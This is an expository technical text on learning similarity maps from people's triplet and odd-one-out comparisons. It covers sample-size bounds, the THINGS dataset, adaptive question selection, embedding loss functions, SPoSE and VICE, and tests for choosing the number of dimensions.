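A good fit is not evidence of anything if a map could have fitted any set of answers. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of questions for which maps can reproduce every combination of answers. Let ε be the error that researchers will tolerate beyond that of the best possible map. If some map fits everybody's answers perfectly, the number of answers needed is roughly the VC dimension divided by ε. If no map does, which is the realistic case with people, the number is roughly the VC dimension divided by ε². With ε = 0.1, the realistic case therefore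 needs about ten times as many answers, ignoring constants.

These assumptions are weaker than those of Jain and colleagues in one useful way, because the questions can come from any distribution, as long as researchers draw them independently and the new questions come from the same distribution. For example, a study that asks mostly about desserts gets a guarantee for questions that are mostly about desserts. The guarantee also holds whether answers don't fit the map because people were careless or because they really disagree. However, it is only relative to the best 66-dimensional map, so if no such map predicts people's answers well, a large sample won't make the predictions good.

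The result also covers some other formats. If people choose the closest of several candidates, the number of answers needed rises by at most the logarithm of the number of candidates. Questions that compare two separate pairs ("are A and B more alike than C and D?") need the same order of answers as anchored triplets, even though there are on the order of n⁴ possible questions of this kind.

Getting every answer right takes more judgments than getting most of them right, and the number needed again includes a logarithmic factor. Just putting the other 1,853 objects in exact order of distance from one reference object means identifying one of 1,853! possible orders, which takes on the order of n log n yes-or-no answers, where n is the number of objects.

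### Leaving out the close calls

A study can collect fewer answers if it excludes comparisons between distances that are almost equal. The larger distance must then be more than 1 + α times the smaller, where α is the margin. With α = 0.2, for example, the study includes a question only if one candidate is over 20% further from the reference than the other.

Alon and colleagues showed that with a margin α, the requirement lies between n/α and n/α², up to logarithmic factors. Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) settled the question in *Optimal VC Dimension of Contrastive Learning with Margin* by proving that the VC dimension is at most of order n/α² for any margin between 0 and 1, whatever the number of dimensions.

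Surprisingly, d disappears. If a map gets every comparison right with margin α, we can flatten it onto a line in a random direction. The longer distance tends to stay longer, so each comparison comes out right with probability at least 1/2 + α/5, and some line must therefore get at least that share right. A line has only one dimension, so by the earlier result it has little capacity to fit noise. If the answers are coin flips and there are enough questions (of order n/α²), some outcomes of the flips are ones for which no line gets a share of 1/2 + α/5 right. No map can fit those answers with margin α, because flattening it would give a line that does.

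Ignoring constants, n/α² is smaller than nd only if the margin α exceeds 1/√d. For 66 dimensions, this threshold is about 0.12, which is also where the matching lower bound by Arvanitakis and colleagues begins to apply. At a margin of 0.2, the requirement falls from about 122,000 judgments to 46,000, and at 0.5 it falls to about 7,400.

Arvanitakis and colleagues tested the prediction by fitting maps with 16, 64 and 256 dimensions at a margin of 0.2. They used up to 1,000 artificial points, and then a neural network's features for up to 5,000 photographs. In both cases, the error on new questions depended on the number of items and answers, but hardly on the number of dimensions.

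The experiments used noise-free answers and rejected every question that lacked the margin, which was possible because the researchers already had the true distances. In a study with people, answers are noisy and nobody knows beforehand which questions are close calls. Researchers can drop questions with split votes afterwards, as *AlignFace* did, but by then they have paid for those answers. The guarantee also doesn't cover close calls, and the best predictor in this setting may be some rule for answering triplets other than a map.

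The table shows the number of judgments each result gives for the THINGS objects. These numbers leave out constant factors and the dependence on the permitted error, which can easily multiply them by a hundred.

| Result | Questions | Noise | Answers needed, by order | n = 1,854, d = 66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Uniform random triplets | Independent errors | d n ln n | 921,000 |
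| Alon and colleagues, d-dimensional map | Any distribution | Any, at a higher cost | nd | 122,000 |
| Alon and colleagues, arbitrary distances | Any distribution | Any, at a higher cost | n² | 3.4 million |
| Arvanitakis and colleagues, margin of 0.2 | Only those with the margin | None | n/α² | 46,000 |

All of these results assume that a computer can find the best map from the answers. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo, 2026) shows that, under a standard conjecture about computational difficulty, no efficient program can always do so. Even when some map satisfies almost all the triplets, the program may not find one that gets noticeably more than half of them right, and guessing would get half. The paper's hard cases are artificial, and common fitting programs usually fit their training triplets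 almost perfectly. Still, a poor map could be the fault of the fitting program rather than a sign of too few answers.

### A bound that matches the THINGS data

None of the theorems so far describes the THINGS data exactly. The workers made odd-one-out judgments, so guessing is right a third of the time instead of half. Zheng and colleagues also modelled similarity with the dot product of two objects' coordinates, which is large when both objects score highly on the same dimensions. Ordinary distances predicted the judgments slightly worse. The counting argument should carry over with different constants, since a difference between two dot products is also a polynomial of degree two.

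Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, derived a bound for this question and this model. They round each coordinate to one of k + 1 levels, for instance zero, very low, low, medium and high. There are then only (k + 1)^(nd) possible maps. For any one map, the chance that its error on N random questions is misleading by more than ε shrinks exponentially with N, and adding up this chance over all the maps gives a sufficient number of answers:

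N ≥ (nd ln(k + 1) + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest k = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001. With these values, the formula requires about 9.8 million answers for 1,854 objects and 66 dimensions. Hebart and colleagues fitted their map to 4.10 million answers. For that number, the formula guarantees that the error on new questions is at most about 15 percentage points above the error on the answers used for fitting. This guarantee is meaningful because their map beats guessing by about 31 points, but it assumes that rounding the coordinates reduces accuracy only slightly. Planners also have to enter the number of dimensions into the formula before they know how many they need. Hebart and colleagues started their fits with 90, which would raise the requirement to 13.4 million answers.

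### When THINGS stopped improving

In practice, accuracy levelled off much earlier. The first 1.46 million answers gave a map that predicted 64.6% of new answers. After Hebart and colleagues more than tripled the data, accuracy was 64.1%. There was little room for improvement because people disagree so often that no single model could have got much beyond 68%.

Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted maps to small parts of the first dataset. With 5% of it, about 70,000 answers, the original fitting method did only slightly better than guessing. That is fewer answers than the 90,846 coordinates of the 49-dimensional map that Zheng and colleagues had fitted to the whole dataset. With 10%, the results varied a lot from one run to the next. Muttenthaler and colleagues' own method did much better than guessing even with 5%. It starts from stronger assumptions about the coordinates, which partly make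 up for missing data. So nd seems a fair guide to the number of answers at which fitting starts to fail, though a better fitting method can lower that number.

Hebart and colleagues had a different reason to go on collecting. Although accuracy had levelled off, the number of dimensions in the fitted map was still rising. They took the first dataset in steps of 100,000 answers, up to 1.4 million, and fitted four maps at each step. Then they fitted a curve of the form

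dimensions = a + b·e^(−cx)

to the averages, where x is the number of answers. The curve levelled off at 67.5 dimensions, with a 95% confidence interval from 62 to 75, and predicted about 66.5 dimensions at 4.5 to 5 million answers. They settled on a target of about 5 million as a compromise between completeness and cost, and added 10% to allow for careless workers.

A total of 14,025 workers gave 5.52 million answers. Hebart and colleagues discarded 15% of these in quality checks, which left 4.70 million from 12,340 people. The questions were random but balanced so that each pair of objects came up about equally often. On average, a pair appeared with eight of its 1,852 possible third objects.

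The final map had 66 dimensions, up from 49 and almost exactly as predicted. This is good evidence that researchers can use a pilot dataset to plan a larger one, but weaker evidence that people use about 66 dimensions to compare objects, because the number also depends on the fitting method. Muttenthaler and colleagues' method extracted an average of 44 dimensions from the first dataset, compared with 52 for the original method, with practically the same accuracy.

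The additional answers did improve the finer detail. Some of the new dimensions split up old ones, for example by separating plants from greenness, and desserts got their own dimension where the earlier map had only food. Hebart and colleagues also compared both maps with eight existing sets of similarity ratings within categories such as animals, fruit and furniture. The map from the larger dataset predicted seven of the eight better, although the average gain in correlation was only 0.04.

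Such gains barely change overall accuracy, because few random questions test them. Suppose a category contains 5% of the objects, or about 93 of them. Only one random question in 8,000 will contain only its members, so 4.7 million answers will cover about 590 of the roughly 130,000 possible questions within the category. Most of the other answers compare objects as different as a dessert, a hammer and a bus. Hebart and colleagues doubt that more answers of this kind would be worth the cost, and suggest that future studies concentrate on similarity within categories and on differences between people.

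## Choosing which comparisons to show

Because answers constrain one another, many randomly chosen questions add little information. Adaptive selection, a form of active learning, uses the answers collected so far to choose the next question.

Tamuz and colleagues use items grouped like a family tree to show how choosing questions could reduce the number of comparisons needed. Suppose there are 16 groups of dishes. With random questions, it takes on the order of 16 comparisons before a dish is compared with another from its own group. A program that chooses its questions could find which half of the tree the dish belongs to, then which quarter, and reach the right group in four steps. People's answers are noisier and their groups less tidy than in this example, so the reduction in practice has been much smaller.

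### The Crowd Kernel rule

An obvious approach is to ask the question whose answer is closest to a coin flip. But a program may already know that people are evenly split on a question, perhaps because the three items have nothing to do with one another, and asking again would teach it nothing. The Crowd Kernel algorithm by Tamuz and colleagues instead estimates how much an answer would reveal about where an item lies. It works as follows:

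1. Ask 10 random anchored triplets with each item as the reference, and fit a map to the answers.
2. Take one item, say the tiramisu, and treat the positions of all the others as known. Assume at first that the tiramisu is equally likely to be at any of those positions.
3. Update these probabilities with the answers already given about tiramisu. If people found it closer to b than to c, multiply the probability of each position x by roughly δ(x,c) / (δ(x,b) + δ(x,c)), where δ is the squared distance. Call the resulting distribution τ.
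4. For each candidate pair b and c, calculate the expected gain in information, H(τ) − p·H(τ_b) − (1 − p)·H(τ_c). Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, p is the predicted probability that people choose b, and τ_b and τ_c are the distributions that would follow from each answer.
5. Ask about the pair with the largest gain. Do the same for every other item, refit the map to all the answers, and repeat for about 25 rounds.

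For example, suppose the tiramisu has four equally likely positions, two among the desserts and two among the meats. If it is among the desserts, 90% of people will say it is more like cheesecake than steak, and if it is among the meats, 10% will. Averaged over the four positions, the predicted answer is an even split, and asking the question gives about 0.53 bits of information about the tiramisu's position. A question that would split people evenly at all four positions has the same predicted split but gives no information.

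The link function also affects which questions the program picks. Tamuz and colleagues found that the logistic model fitted their data well but led the program to pick poor questions. They give the example of a map with one dimension, hair length, and a person whose hair length is either x or x + 1. With a logistic link function, the program would compare this person with someone bald and someone whose hair length is 2x + 1. With the ratio in step 3, it would use people whose hair lengths are x and x + 1, which is a much better test.

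The assumption in step 2 is a simplification, because the other positions are also uncertain early in a study. The rule does not account for what an answer would reveal about b and c. Even so, *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning* (2019) described the rule as the state of the art eight years later.

Tamuz and colleagues tested the rule on 225 images: 75 neckties, 75 floor tiles and 75 flags. They scored each map with a version of Twenty Questions, in which one program secretly picked an image and another asked 20 triplets about it, then ranked all the images from most to least likely. A map built from 10 random and 12 adaptive triplets per image scored as well as one built from 35 random triplets per image. Adaptive selection therefore needed 37% fewer answers. Over the whole set, that is 2,925 fewer answers, or about two hours less work at their workers' pace.

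This figure applies to one level of performance. Tamuz and colleagues expected little advantage with very little data, because the map is then too poor to guide the choice of questions, or with a lot of data, because random questions have by then covered everything.

### The fewest questions that could be enough

Jamieson and Nowak, in *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data*, calculated a minimum for the number of answers needed to determine a map that gives the right answer to every possible anchored triplet. This minimum applies to any way of choosing questions.

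Suppose k dishes have known positions on a flat map, and we want to add one more. For each pair of the k dishes, we draw the line of points equally far from both. The new dish is closer to whichever of the two is on its side of the line. These lines divide the map into cells, and ordering the k dishes by their distance from a point gives the same result for every point in a cell. To answer every question about which of two dishes the new one is closer to, we need to find its cell.

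In d dimensions the lines become hyperplanes, and the number of cells C(k,d) follows the rule

C(k,d) = C(k − 1,d) + (k − 1)·C(k − 1,d − 1)

with C(1,d) = 1 and C(k,0) = 1. For large k this is about k^(2d) / (2^d d!). With 99 dishes on a flat map there are about 11.6 million cells. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possible cells, so finding the right one takes at least 24 answers. Without a map to limit the possible orders, it would take at least 519.

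Placing a new item among k others in d dimensions takes on the order of d log k answers, so placing all n items takes on the order of dn log n. For 100 dishes on a flat map, adding up the exact counts gives about 1,760 answers. Choosing comparisons carefully can't reduce this number, because it depends on the number of cells and how little one answer can reveal.

Random selection is far worse at this task. A cell on a flat map has at least two sides, and each side comes from a particular question. A random half of all the questions will include the questions for every side at most about a quarter of the time. Jamieson and Nowak prove that random selection needs nearly all the answers, on the order of n³.

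But few studies need every answer to be right. The last questions to be settled are those where the options are nearly tied, and people disagree on those anyway. Jain and colleagues had already shown that on the order of dn log n random questions are enough to predict most answers, and Alon and colleagues reduced this to dn. An adaptive program still has to estimate nd coordinates and gets at most one bit from each answer, so it can reduce the number of questions by a constant factor but can't change how that number grows with n and d.

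There may not be much room to reduce the constant factor either. Vankadara, Lohaus and colleagues (2019), in *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms*, ran about 500 experiments with artificial answers and found that roughly 2dn log n random triplets were enough for a good reconstruction of n items in d dimensions. For 100 dishes on a flat map, that would be about 1,840 triplets. With fewer than a quarter as many, no fitting method did better than a random map on most datasets.

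Jamieson and Nowak also proposed an algorithm that they conjecture comes within a constant factor of their minimum. It adds one item at a time and, before each question, checks whether both possible answers are consistent with the answers it already has. If only one is, it records that answer and skips the question. In simulations with up to 30 points, it needed far fewer questions than sorting each item's neighbours separately. The simulated answers were always right, but a person's early mistake could lead the algorithm to fill in further wrong answers that it never checks. Jamieson and Nowak estimate that guarding against this would multiply the number of questions by another factor of log n, which could cancel much of the reduction.

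### Landmarks and fixed designs

A simpler approach is to compare every item with the same few landmarks. *Landmark Ordinal Embedding* (Ghosh, Chen and Yue, 2019) uses answers to random questions that have a landmark as the reference. If cheesecake is a landmark, the answers show how much further the steak is from it than the tiramisu is, but not how far away either one is. Each landmark's distances are therefore off by an unknown constant. With at least d + 3 landmarks (five for a flat map), the geometry determines these constants, because the distances among the landmarks must fit in d dimensions. The program can then place all the other items by their distances from the landmarks.

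The landmark method mainly saves computing time. With 100,000 artificial points, standard methods took around six times as long to reach a similar accuracy. But the landmark method needs more answers. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a number growing as d⁸n log n is enough, though they believe this can be improved. They suggest using the landmark map as a starting point for a more accurate method. On Wilber and colleagues' 100 foods, this cut the average fitting time from 9.9 seconds to 8.0, a negligible saving compared with the hours people spend answering.

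Landmarks saved few questions in Jamieson and Nowak's simulations, where a landmark method needed nearly as many as sorting every item's neighbours separately. Those simulations required every answer to be right. *Some theory for ordinal embedding* (2015) shows that landmarks do better under a looser requirement, because a map that respects the landmark comparisons will approximately respect all the others if the landmarks fill the space densely enough. Still, Vankadara and colleagues found that two landmark methods had no consistent advantage in accuracy or running time.

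Researchers can also fix the whole list of questions in advance by rule rather than at random. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) does this for 250 videos, which form 31,125 pairs. A program repeatedly picks the triplet that contains the most pairs not yet covered, until every pair has appeared. Since a triplet covers at most three pairs, this takes at least 10,375 triplets. The design suits studies that estimate each pair's similarity directly from the answers, and it doesn't require refitting a model while people work, but the estimate for a pair that appears only once is very rough.

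### Using what is already known about the items

The methods so far assume that nothing is known about the items in advance, but researchers often have some information about them. *Active Perceptual Similarity Modeling with Auxiliary Information* (Heim, Berger and colleagues, 2015) gives each item two sets of coordinates. The first set consists of known features, such as how sweet a dish is, each multiplied by a weight that the program learns from people's answers. The second set can represent whatever the features miss. The program then chooses questions to reduce uncertainty about both the weights and the second set of coordinates.

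The test used 73 of the 100 foods, those for which the recipe site had scores for six tastes. On their own, the scores were almost useless, giving the wrong answer to 46% of the triplets. Yet adding them to the map consistently reduced its errors. The program gave sweetness a large weight and often ignored sourness and spiciness. Adaptive selection also beat random selection, by the widest margin in the middle rounds.

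For a stricter test, Heim and colleagues had three workers answer each of the 296,310 anchored triplets of 85 shoes, so an adaptive program could request any triplet and get a real person's answer. The gap between adaptive and random selection was much smaller in this test. Without features, the Crowd Kernel rule also started slowly on the shoes. In a simulation with 250 artificial items, both adaptive methods did worse than random selection in the first few rounds, but the one with features had overtaken random selection by the fourth.

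Features from a pretrained neural network can also help choose which comparisons to show. *Beyond Labels* (2026) uses them to select ranking and selection questions, and reports up to 85% fewer interactions than with conventional active labelling. That figure comes from simulated annotators and measures interactions rather than time, and ranking several items takes longer than giving one label.

If a study tests whether a network represents similarity as people do, researchers should not use that network's features to build the map of human judgments. Where human answers are scarce, the features would bias the map towards the network and make the two look more alike than they are.

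### A test with a live crowd

Replaying recorded answers misses many of the problems that can arise when hundreds of people answer at once. *NEXT* (Jamieson, Jain and colleagues) describes an open-source system for testing adaptive methods on live crowds. In one experiment, 400 people compared 30 computer-generated shapes that varied only in smoothness. Each person answered 50 triplets, and the system randomly assigned each question to one of four selection methods or to a separate test set. The methods were random selection, a rule that picks the questions whose answers are most uncertain, and two versions of the information-gain rule. Each method collected about 4,000 answers.

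The adaptive methods predicted the test answers no better than random selection. The uncertainty rule may have been slightly better at identifying each shape's nearest neighbour, but the results were too imprecise to tell, and repeating the experiment led to the same conclusions. In simulations with random errors and a similar load, the uncertainty rule had clearly outperformed all the others. Jamieson and colleagues suspect that the adaptive methods work poorly with the way real people answer, though they can't rule out a fault in their implementation.

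The test also made it hard for adaptive selection to outperform random selection. Thirty shapes form only 12,180 possible triplets, and each method collected enough answers to cover about a third of them. Random selection is unlikely to waste many questions on such a small set.

Adaptive selection did much better with preferences on the same system. Another 1,250 people each saw 25 pairs of captions for a *New Yorker* cartoon and picked the funnier caption in each pair. The two best adaptive methods estimated the scores of the top captions with about half the uncertainty of the other methods, which suggests that they needed only a quarter as many answers for the same precision. A search for the funniest caption can soon drop the dull ones, whereas a map needs a position for every item.

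### Delays, stale maps and test sets

People notice delays of more than about 400 milliseconds. Jamieson and colleagues estimate that, after network delays, a system has only 50 to 100 milliseconds to process an answer, refit the map and choose the next question. The Crowd Kernel rule took seconds per item on 2011 computers. Researchers can choose questions in large batches, but the later questions in each batch then rest on an outdated map. They can also update more often and choose less carefully. Both approaches lose some of the benefit of using earlier answers to choose the next question.

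Adaptive selection also makes accuracy harder to measure. A program that selects difficult questions collects an unrepresentative sample of answers, so a map's accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary questions. Jamieson and colleagues therefore collected about a fifth of their answers on randomly chosen questions, to use as a test set. A study that chooses all its questions at random can simply hold back some of its answers for testing. Adaptive studies are also harder to repeat, because other researchers need the whole system that chose the questions as well as the data.

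Wilber and colleagues argue for changing the screen workers see instead of the algorithm that selects comparisons. Even at equal hourly wages, their grids save more money than the Crowd Kernel rule did and require no refitting during the study.

### When adaptive selection is worth it

Adaptive selection pays for itself if

s · m · t > F

where m is the number of answers that random selection would need, s is the share of them that adaptive selection saves, t is the time per answer, and F is the extra time needed to set up and run the system. Take the 37% saving that Tamuz and colleagues found and 2.5 seconds per triplet. If setting up takes a 40-hour week, a study has to need about 155,000 random answers to break even. At 35 answers per item, that means more than 4,400 items, and even this assumes that a programmer's hour costs no more than a crowd worker's.

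For most crowd studies, random questions on an efficient screen are the better choice. Adaptive questions can be better when answers are scarce or expensive, as when they come from specialists or when the map is of a single person's judgments. At the same rates, they would cut the time one person needs for 100 items from almost two and a half hours to about an hour and a half. Even then, it makes sense to begin with about 10 random questions per item and to keep a random comparison group until it is clear that the adaptive questions work better.

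## Fitting the map and choosing its dimensions

Once the answers are in, a program has to find the points. It starts from random positions and calculates how probable the current map makes each answer. If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these probabilities. It's easier to add logarithms than to multiply thousands of small numbers, so the program looks for the points that minimise

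loss = −Σ ln p

where p is the probability that the map gives to the answer the person chose. An answer with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and an answer with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. The program works out how a small move of each point would change the total, moves the points in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times.

The usual methods fit the map by minimizing a smooth loss, which works better than minimizing the number of answers the map gets wrong. That number usually stays the same when a point moves slightly, so the program can't use it to choose which way to move the point.

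### How each method treats a wrong answer

Suppose the reference is tiramisu and a worker clicks on steak instead of cheesecake, perhaps by mistake. Let a be the distance on the map from the reference to the chosen item, and b the distance from the reference to the rejected one. The answer agrees with the map if a is smaller than b. The last three columns give the loss for an answer that agrees with the map, one that disagrees with it, and one that disagrees badly.

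| Method | Loss for one answer | a = 1, b = 3 | a = 3, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized non-metric multidimensional scaling (GNMDS) | max(0, 1 + a² − b²) | 0 | 9 | 100 |
| Soft ordinal embedding (SOE), squared version | max(0, 1 + a − b)² | 0 | 9 | 100 |
| Stochastic triplet embedding (STE) | ln(1 + exp(a² − b²)) | 0.0003 | 8.0 | 99 |
| Crowd Kernel, with μ close to 0 | −ln((μ + b²) / (2μ + a² + b²)) | 0.1 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
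| Heavy-tailed STE (t-STE), with α = 1 | ln(1 + ((α + a²) / (α + b²))^((α+1)/2)) | 0.2 | 1.8 | 3.9 |

GNMDS and SOE ignore an answer once the map satisfies it by a margin of 1. The margin also stops the program from putting every item on the same point. GNMDS adds a penalty on the points' squared distances from the centre, while SOE has nothing to tune. In *Local Ordinal Embedding*, Terada and von Luxburg (2014) designed SOE to account for both how many answers a map violates and how badly it violates them. Some programs leave the SOE loss unsquared, which gives 3 and 10 in the last two columns.

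The other three methods assign probabilities to the answers, so their losses never reach zero. Even after the map satisfies an answer, fitting continues to pull the chosen item closer and push the rejected one away. Van der Maaten and Weinberger (2012) argue in *Stochastic Triplet Embedding* that satisfying the answers isn't enough to make a map accurate.

The methods differ most on answers that the map badly violates. When a goes from 3 to 10, the pull on the steak and the tiramisu more than triples under GNMDS, STE and squared SOE, but falls by more than half under Crowd Kernel and t-STE. One mistaken click can therefore noticeably distort an STE map if few other answers involve the same dishes, but it has little effect on a t-STE map. However, fitting starts from random points, so the map at first badly violates many good answers too, and t-STE also pulls weakly on those.

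t-STE usually sets α = d − 1, which is 1 for a two-dimensional map. *Learning Concept Embeddings* (2015) proves that at α = 1 the t-STE loss is identical to the Crowd Kernel loss with μ = 1. Tamuz and colleagues added μ because without it, doubling or halving the whole map leaves every probability unchanged, and the fitted coordinates can become extremely large or small.

### Comparing the methods

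Vankadara and colleagues compared ten methods, including a neural network of their own, on points whose true positions they knew. They calculated triplet answers from the true distances, fitted maps to those answers, and tested the maps on new triplets. In their general comparison, which used six datasets of between 1,800 and 581,000 items, SOE made the fewest errors on every dataset. It was also the only method whose error on the training answers always fell to nearly zero. GNMDS and the original Crowd Kernel method were among the worst.

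This was surprising because GNMDS has a theoretical advantage. It searches for the Gram matrix instead of the points, which makes the problem convex, so it can't get stuck in a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. SOE can get stuck in principle, but it didn't in these tests. SOE also has far fewer numbers to fit because it works with the points directly. For 100 dishes on a flat map, it fits 200 numbers instead of 10,000.

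The results don't establish that SOE is best for human judgments. Ulrike von Luxburg, who helped develop SOE, also co-wrote the comparison. More importantly, a near-zero training error is only desirable if the answers are right. When Vankadara and colleagues added moderate or high noise, SOE, STE, t-STE and a version of Crowd Kernel that moves the points directly all performed about equally well. Crowd answers are often that noisy, so the choice among these four probably matters little. Researchers can also try more than one method on their own data. *Synthesis and perceptual scaling of high-resolution naturalistic images using Stable Diffusion*, for example, compares the errors of SOE and t-STE on held-out answers.

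Haghiri, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison-Based Framework for Psychophysics*, used a simulation to plan how many answers to collect. They placed items at random in a three-dimensional cube, drew random triplets, and flipped 10% of the answers. They set the number of triplets to

3n log₂ n

which is 1,993 for 100 items. With this many, the accuracy of the fitted maps stayed about the same for sets of up to 300 items, so they concluded that 2,000 triplets should give a meaningful map of 100. In their laboratory, one person could answer 2,000 triplets in a session of about 75 minutes.

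Methods that rank all the pairs by distance, without assuming that the items lie in a space, predicted poorly from so few answers. But the simulation favoured maps, because the points lay in three dimensions and the fitted maps also had three. If people compare the items on more than three dimensions, 2,000 answers may be too few.

Haghiri and colleagues also tested whether it helps to ask the same question several times. For 100 items, asking 2,000 triplets three times each and taking the majority answer gave worse predictions than asking 6,000 triplets once. For 20 items, repetition sometimes helped slightly. Twenty items form only 3,420 anchored triplets, so 2,000 of them cover more than half, and new questions add less information.

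### SPoSE, step by step

Unlike the distance methods, Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE), which Zheng and colleagues developed for odd-one-out judgments, produces axes that people can interpret. Researchers still use it in work on AI: *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) takes SPoSE dimensions as its model of how people represent objects. For the 1,854 objects in THINGS, Hebart and colleagues, in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, applied it as follows:

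1. Set aside 10% of the judgments for testing.
2. Give each object 90 random coordinates between 0 and 1.
3. For each judgment, take the dot product of the coordinates for all three pairs of objects. That is, multiply the two objects' values on each dimension and add up the results.
4. Turn the three dot products into probabilities with the softmax function: raise e to the power of each one, then divide by the sum of all three.
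5. Calculate the cross-entropy, which is −ln of the probability of the pair that the person kept together. Add an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of all the coordinates.
6. Adjust the coordinates to lower this total, using 100 judgments at a time and never letting a coordinate fall below zero.
7. When fitting is finished, remove every dimension on which no object reaches 0.1.

To see steps 3 to 5 at work, suppose three dishes have these invented coordinates:

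| Dish | Sweet | Meaty | Brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiramisu | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheesecake | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Steak | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |

The dot product of tiramisu and cheesecake is 1.5 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 2. It is 1 for tiramisu and steak, which share only their colour, and 0.5 for cheesecake and steak. The probability that a person picks the steak as the odd one out is therefore

e² / (e² + e¹ + e^0.5) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1.65) = 0.63

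The probability is 0.23 for cheesecake and 0.14 for tiramisu. The judgment adds −ln 0.63 = 0.46 to the loss if the person picks the steak, and 1.96 if they pick the tiramisu.

The steak's high value for "meaty" makes no difference here because both desserts have a value of zero. If roast chicken replaced the cheesecake, the steak's value could easily decide the answer. Doubling all the coordinates would quadruple the dot products and raise the probability of picking the steak from 63% to 98%. SPoSE can therefore represent pairs that people almost always keep together, whatever the third item is.

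The L1 penalty removes unnecessary dimensions. Suppose two dimensions are nearly identical, and the tiramisu and the cheesecake each have a value of 1 on both. Together the two dimensions add 2 to the dishes' dot product. A single dimension on which both dishes have a value of √2 also adds 2, but the penalty for each dish falls from 2λ to 1.41λ. SPoSE therefore tends to merge the two dimensions, which leaves one of them close to zero. A penalty on squared coordinates wouldn't have this effect, because (√2)² equals 1² + 1². However, SPoSE may also merge two different dimensions if they apply to nearly the same objects.

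The strength of the penalty, λ, affects how many dimensions remain. Researchers fit the model with different values of λ and choose the one that best predicts judgments left out of the fitting. With the λ that Zheng and colleagues chose for the first THINGS dataset, 49 dimensions remained, and a typical object had non-zero values on 14 of them.

### Different random starts

SPoSE can give different results from the same data, depending on the random numbers it starts with. Zheng and colleagues ran it 12 times and got between 47 and 50 dimensions. On average, about 39 of the dimensions in one run matched one in another run with a correlation of at least 0.8, and about ten did not.

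With the larger dataset, Hebart and colleagues ran SPoSE 72 times and chose the most reproducible run. To score a run, they matched each of its dimensions to the most similar dimension in each of the other 71 runs, then averaged the correlations, first across those runs and then across dimensions. The run with the highest score had 66 dimensions and became the published embedding. This procedure avoids choosing an unusual run, but a high average doesn't mean that all 66 dimensions appear in every run.

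Researchers can also report the reproducibility of each dimension separately. *Core dimensions of human material perception*, which adapted SPoSE to anchored triplets, did this with 50 random starts. Of its 36 dimensions, 28 had an average correlation above 0.9 and another six were above 0.8. The researchers then ran the fits again without 18% of the materials, which also removed 45% of the judgments. Reproducibility fell by only 0.07 on average. The dimensions that varied most between random starts also changed most when materials were missing, so comparing random starts seems to be an easy way to find dimensions that depend on a few particular images.

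VICE, the method by Muttenthaler and colleagues, aims to make the results less dependent on the starting point. It keeps the dot products and the softmax but makes four changes:

- It replaces the L1 penalty. That penalty assumes that small coordinates are common and large ones increasingly rare, but the values SPoSE found were mostly either almost zero or spread over a wide range. VICE assumes a mixture of these two groups, so it can push small values towards zero without shrinking the large ones as much.
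- It estimates a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate, instead of a single number.
- It uses these estimates to remove dimensions. A dimension stays only if more than five objects have a value that is above zero with at least 95% probability.
- It stops when the number of dimensions has not changed for a set number of passes through the data, for instance 500.

Muttenthaler and colleagues ran both methods from 20 random starts on the first THINGS dataset. About 87% of the VICE dimensions recurred in other runs with a correlation above 0.8, compared with 81% for SPoSE. The difference was larger for a set of 36 foods, where 87% of the VICE dimensions recurred, compared with 63% for SPoSE. VICE used 5 dimensions for the foods and SPoSE used 16. Both methods predicted about 69% to 70% of the held-out food judgments, so the 11 extra dimensions did not improve accuracy.

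VICE keeps a dimension only if it applies to more than five objects, a rule that suits large datasets better than small ones. Among 1,854 objects, a dimension that applies to only five is probably not important. But in a set of 36 foods, five could be all the fish dishes, and VICE would delete the dimension that sets them apart.

### How many dimensions to use

For distance methods such as SOE, researchers have to choose the number of dimensions themselves. A map with too few dimensions can't represent all the differences people see, while one with too many overfits, meaning it starts to reproduce people's mistakes.

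Künstle, von Luxburg and Wichmann (2022) demonstrate overfitting in *Estimating the perceived dimension of psychophysical stimuli*. They simulated 2,947 noisy triplets for 60 points in three dimensions and fitted maps with different numbers of dimensions. Accuracy on the answers used for fitting kept rising as they added dimensions. Accuracy on held-out answers rose up to three dimensions and then fell, because the extra dimensions had fitted errors that did not recur in those answers. The fall was smaller with more data, and the peak was sometimes not visible with more noise.

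A peak in held-out accuracy can also be due to chance, so Künstle and colleagues propose a statistical test:

1. Divide the answers into ten parts. Fit a map to nine of them, measure its accuracy on the tenth, and do the same with each of the other parts held out.
2. Shuffle the answers and repeat this until there have been ten rounds, which gives 100 accuracies for each number of dimensions.
3. Calculate the gain in accuracy, g, from adding one dimension, for each of the 100 pairs of maps.
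4. Test whether the average gain is above zero, and stop at the first number of dimensions where adding another brings no significant gain.

The 100 gains are not independent, because the maps share most of their training answers. An ordinary t-test would therefore be too confident. With k parts and r rounds, the corrected statistic is

t = mean(g) / (sd(g) · √(1/(rk) + 1/(k − 1)))

With k = r = 10, this t is about 3.5 times smaller than the ordinary t. Künstle and colleagues also correct for testing several numbers of dimensions.

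The test found the right number of dimensions in 73% of 81 simulations, and in 25 of the 27 with low noise. Every error was an underestimate, so the result is best read as a minimum, and people may use more dimensions than the test finds.

For judgments from real people, the number of dimensions the test found didn't always match the number of properties the experimenters had varied. One dataset had 100 versions of a landscape photograph, distorted by varying three settings. The test found two dimensions for two of the three observers and three for the other. In another dataset, the pictures differed only in the slant of a dotted surface, yet five of eight observers needed two or three dimensions. Those five may have judged the slant by several cues, such as the size and density of the dots, and switched between them.

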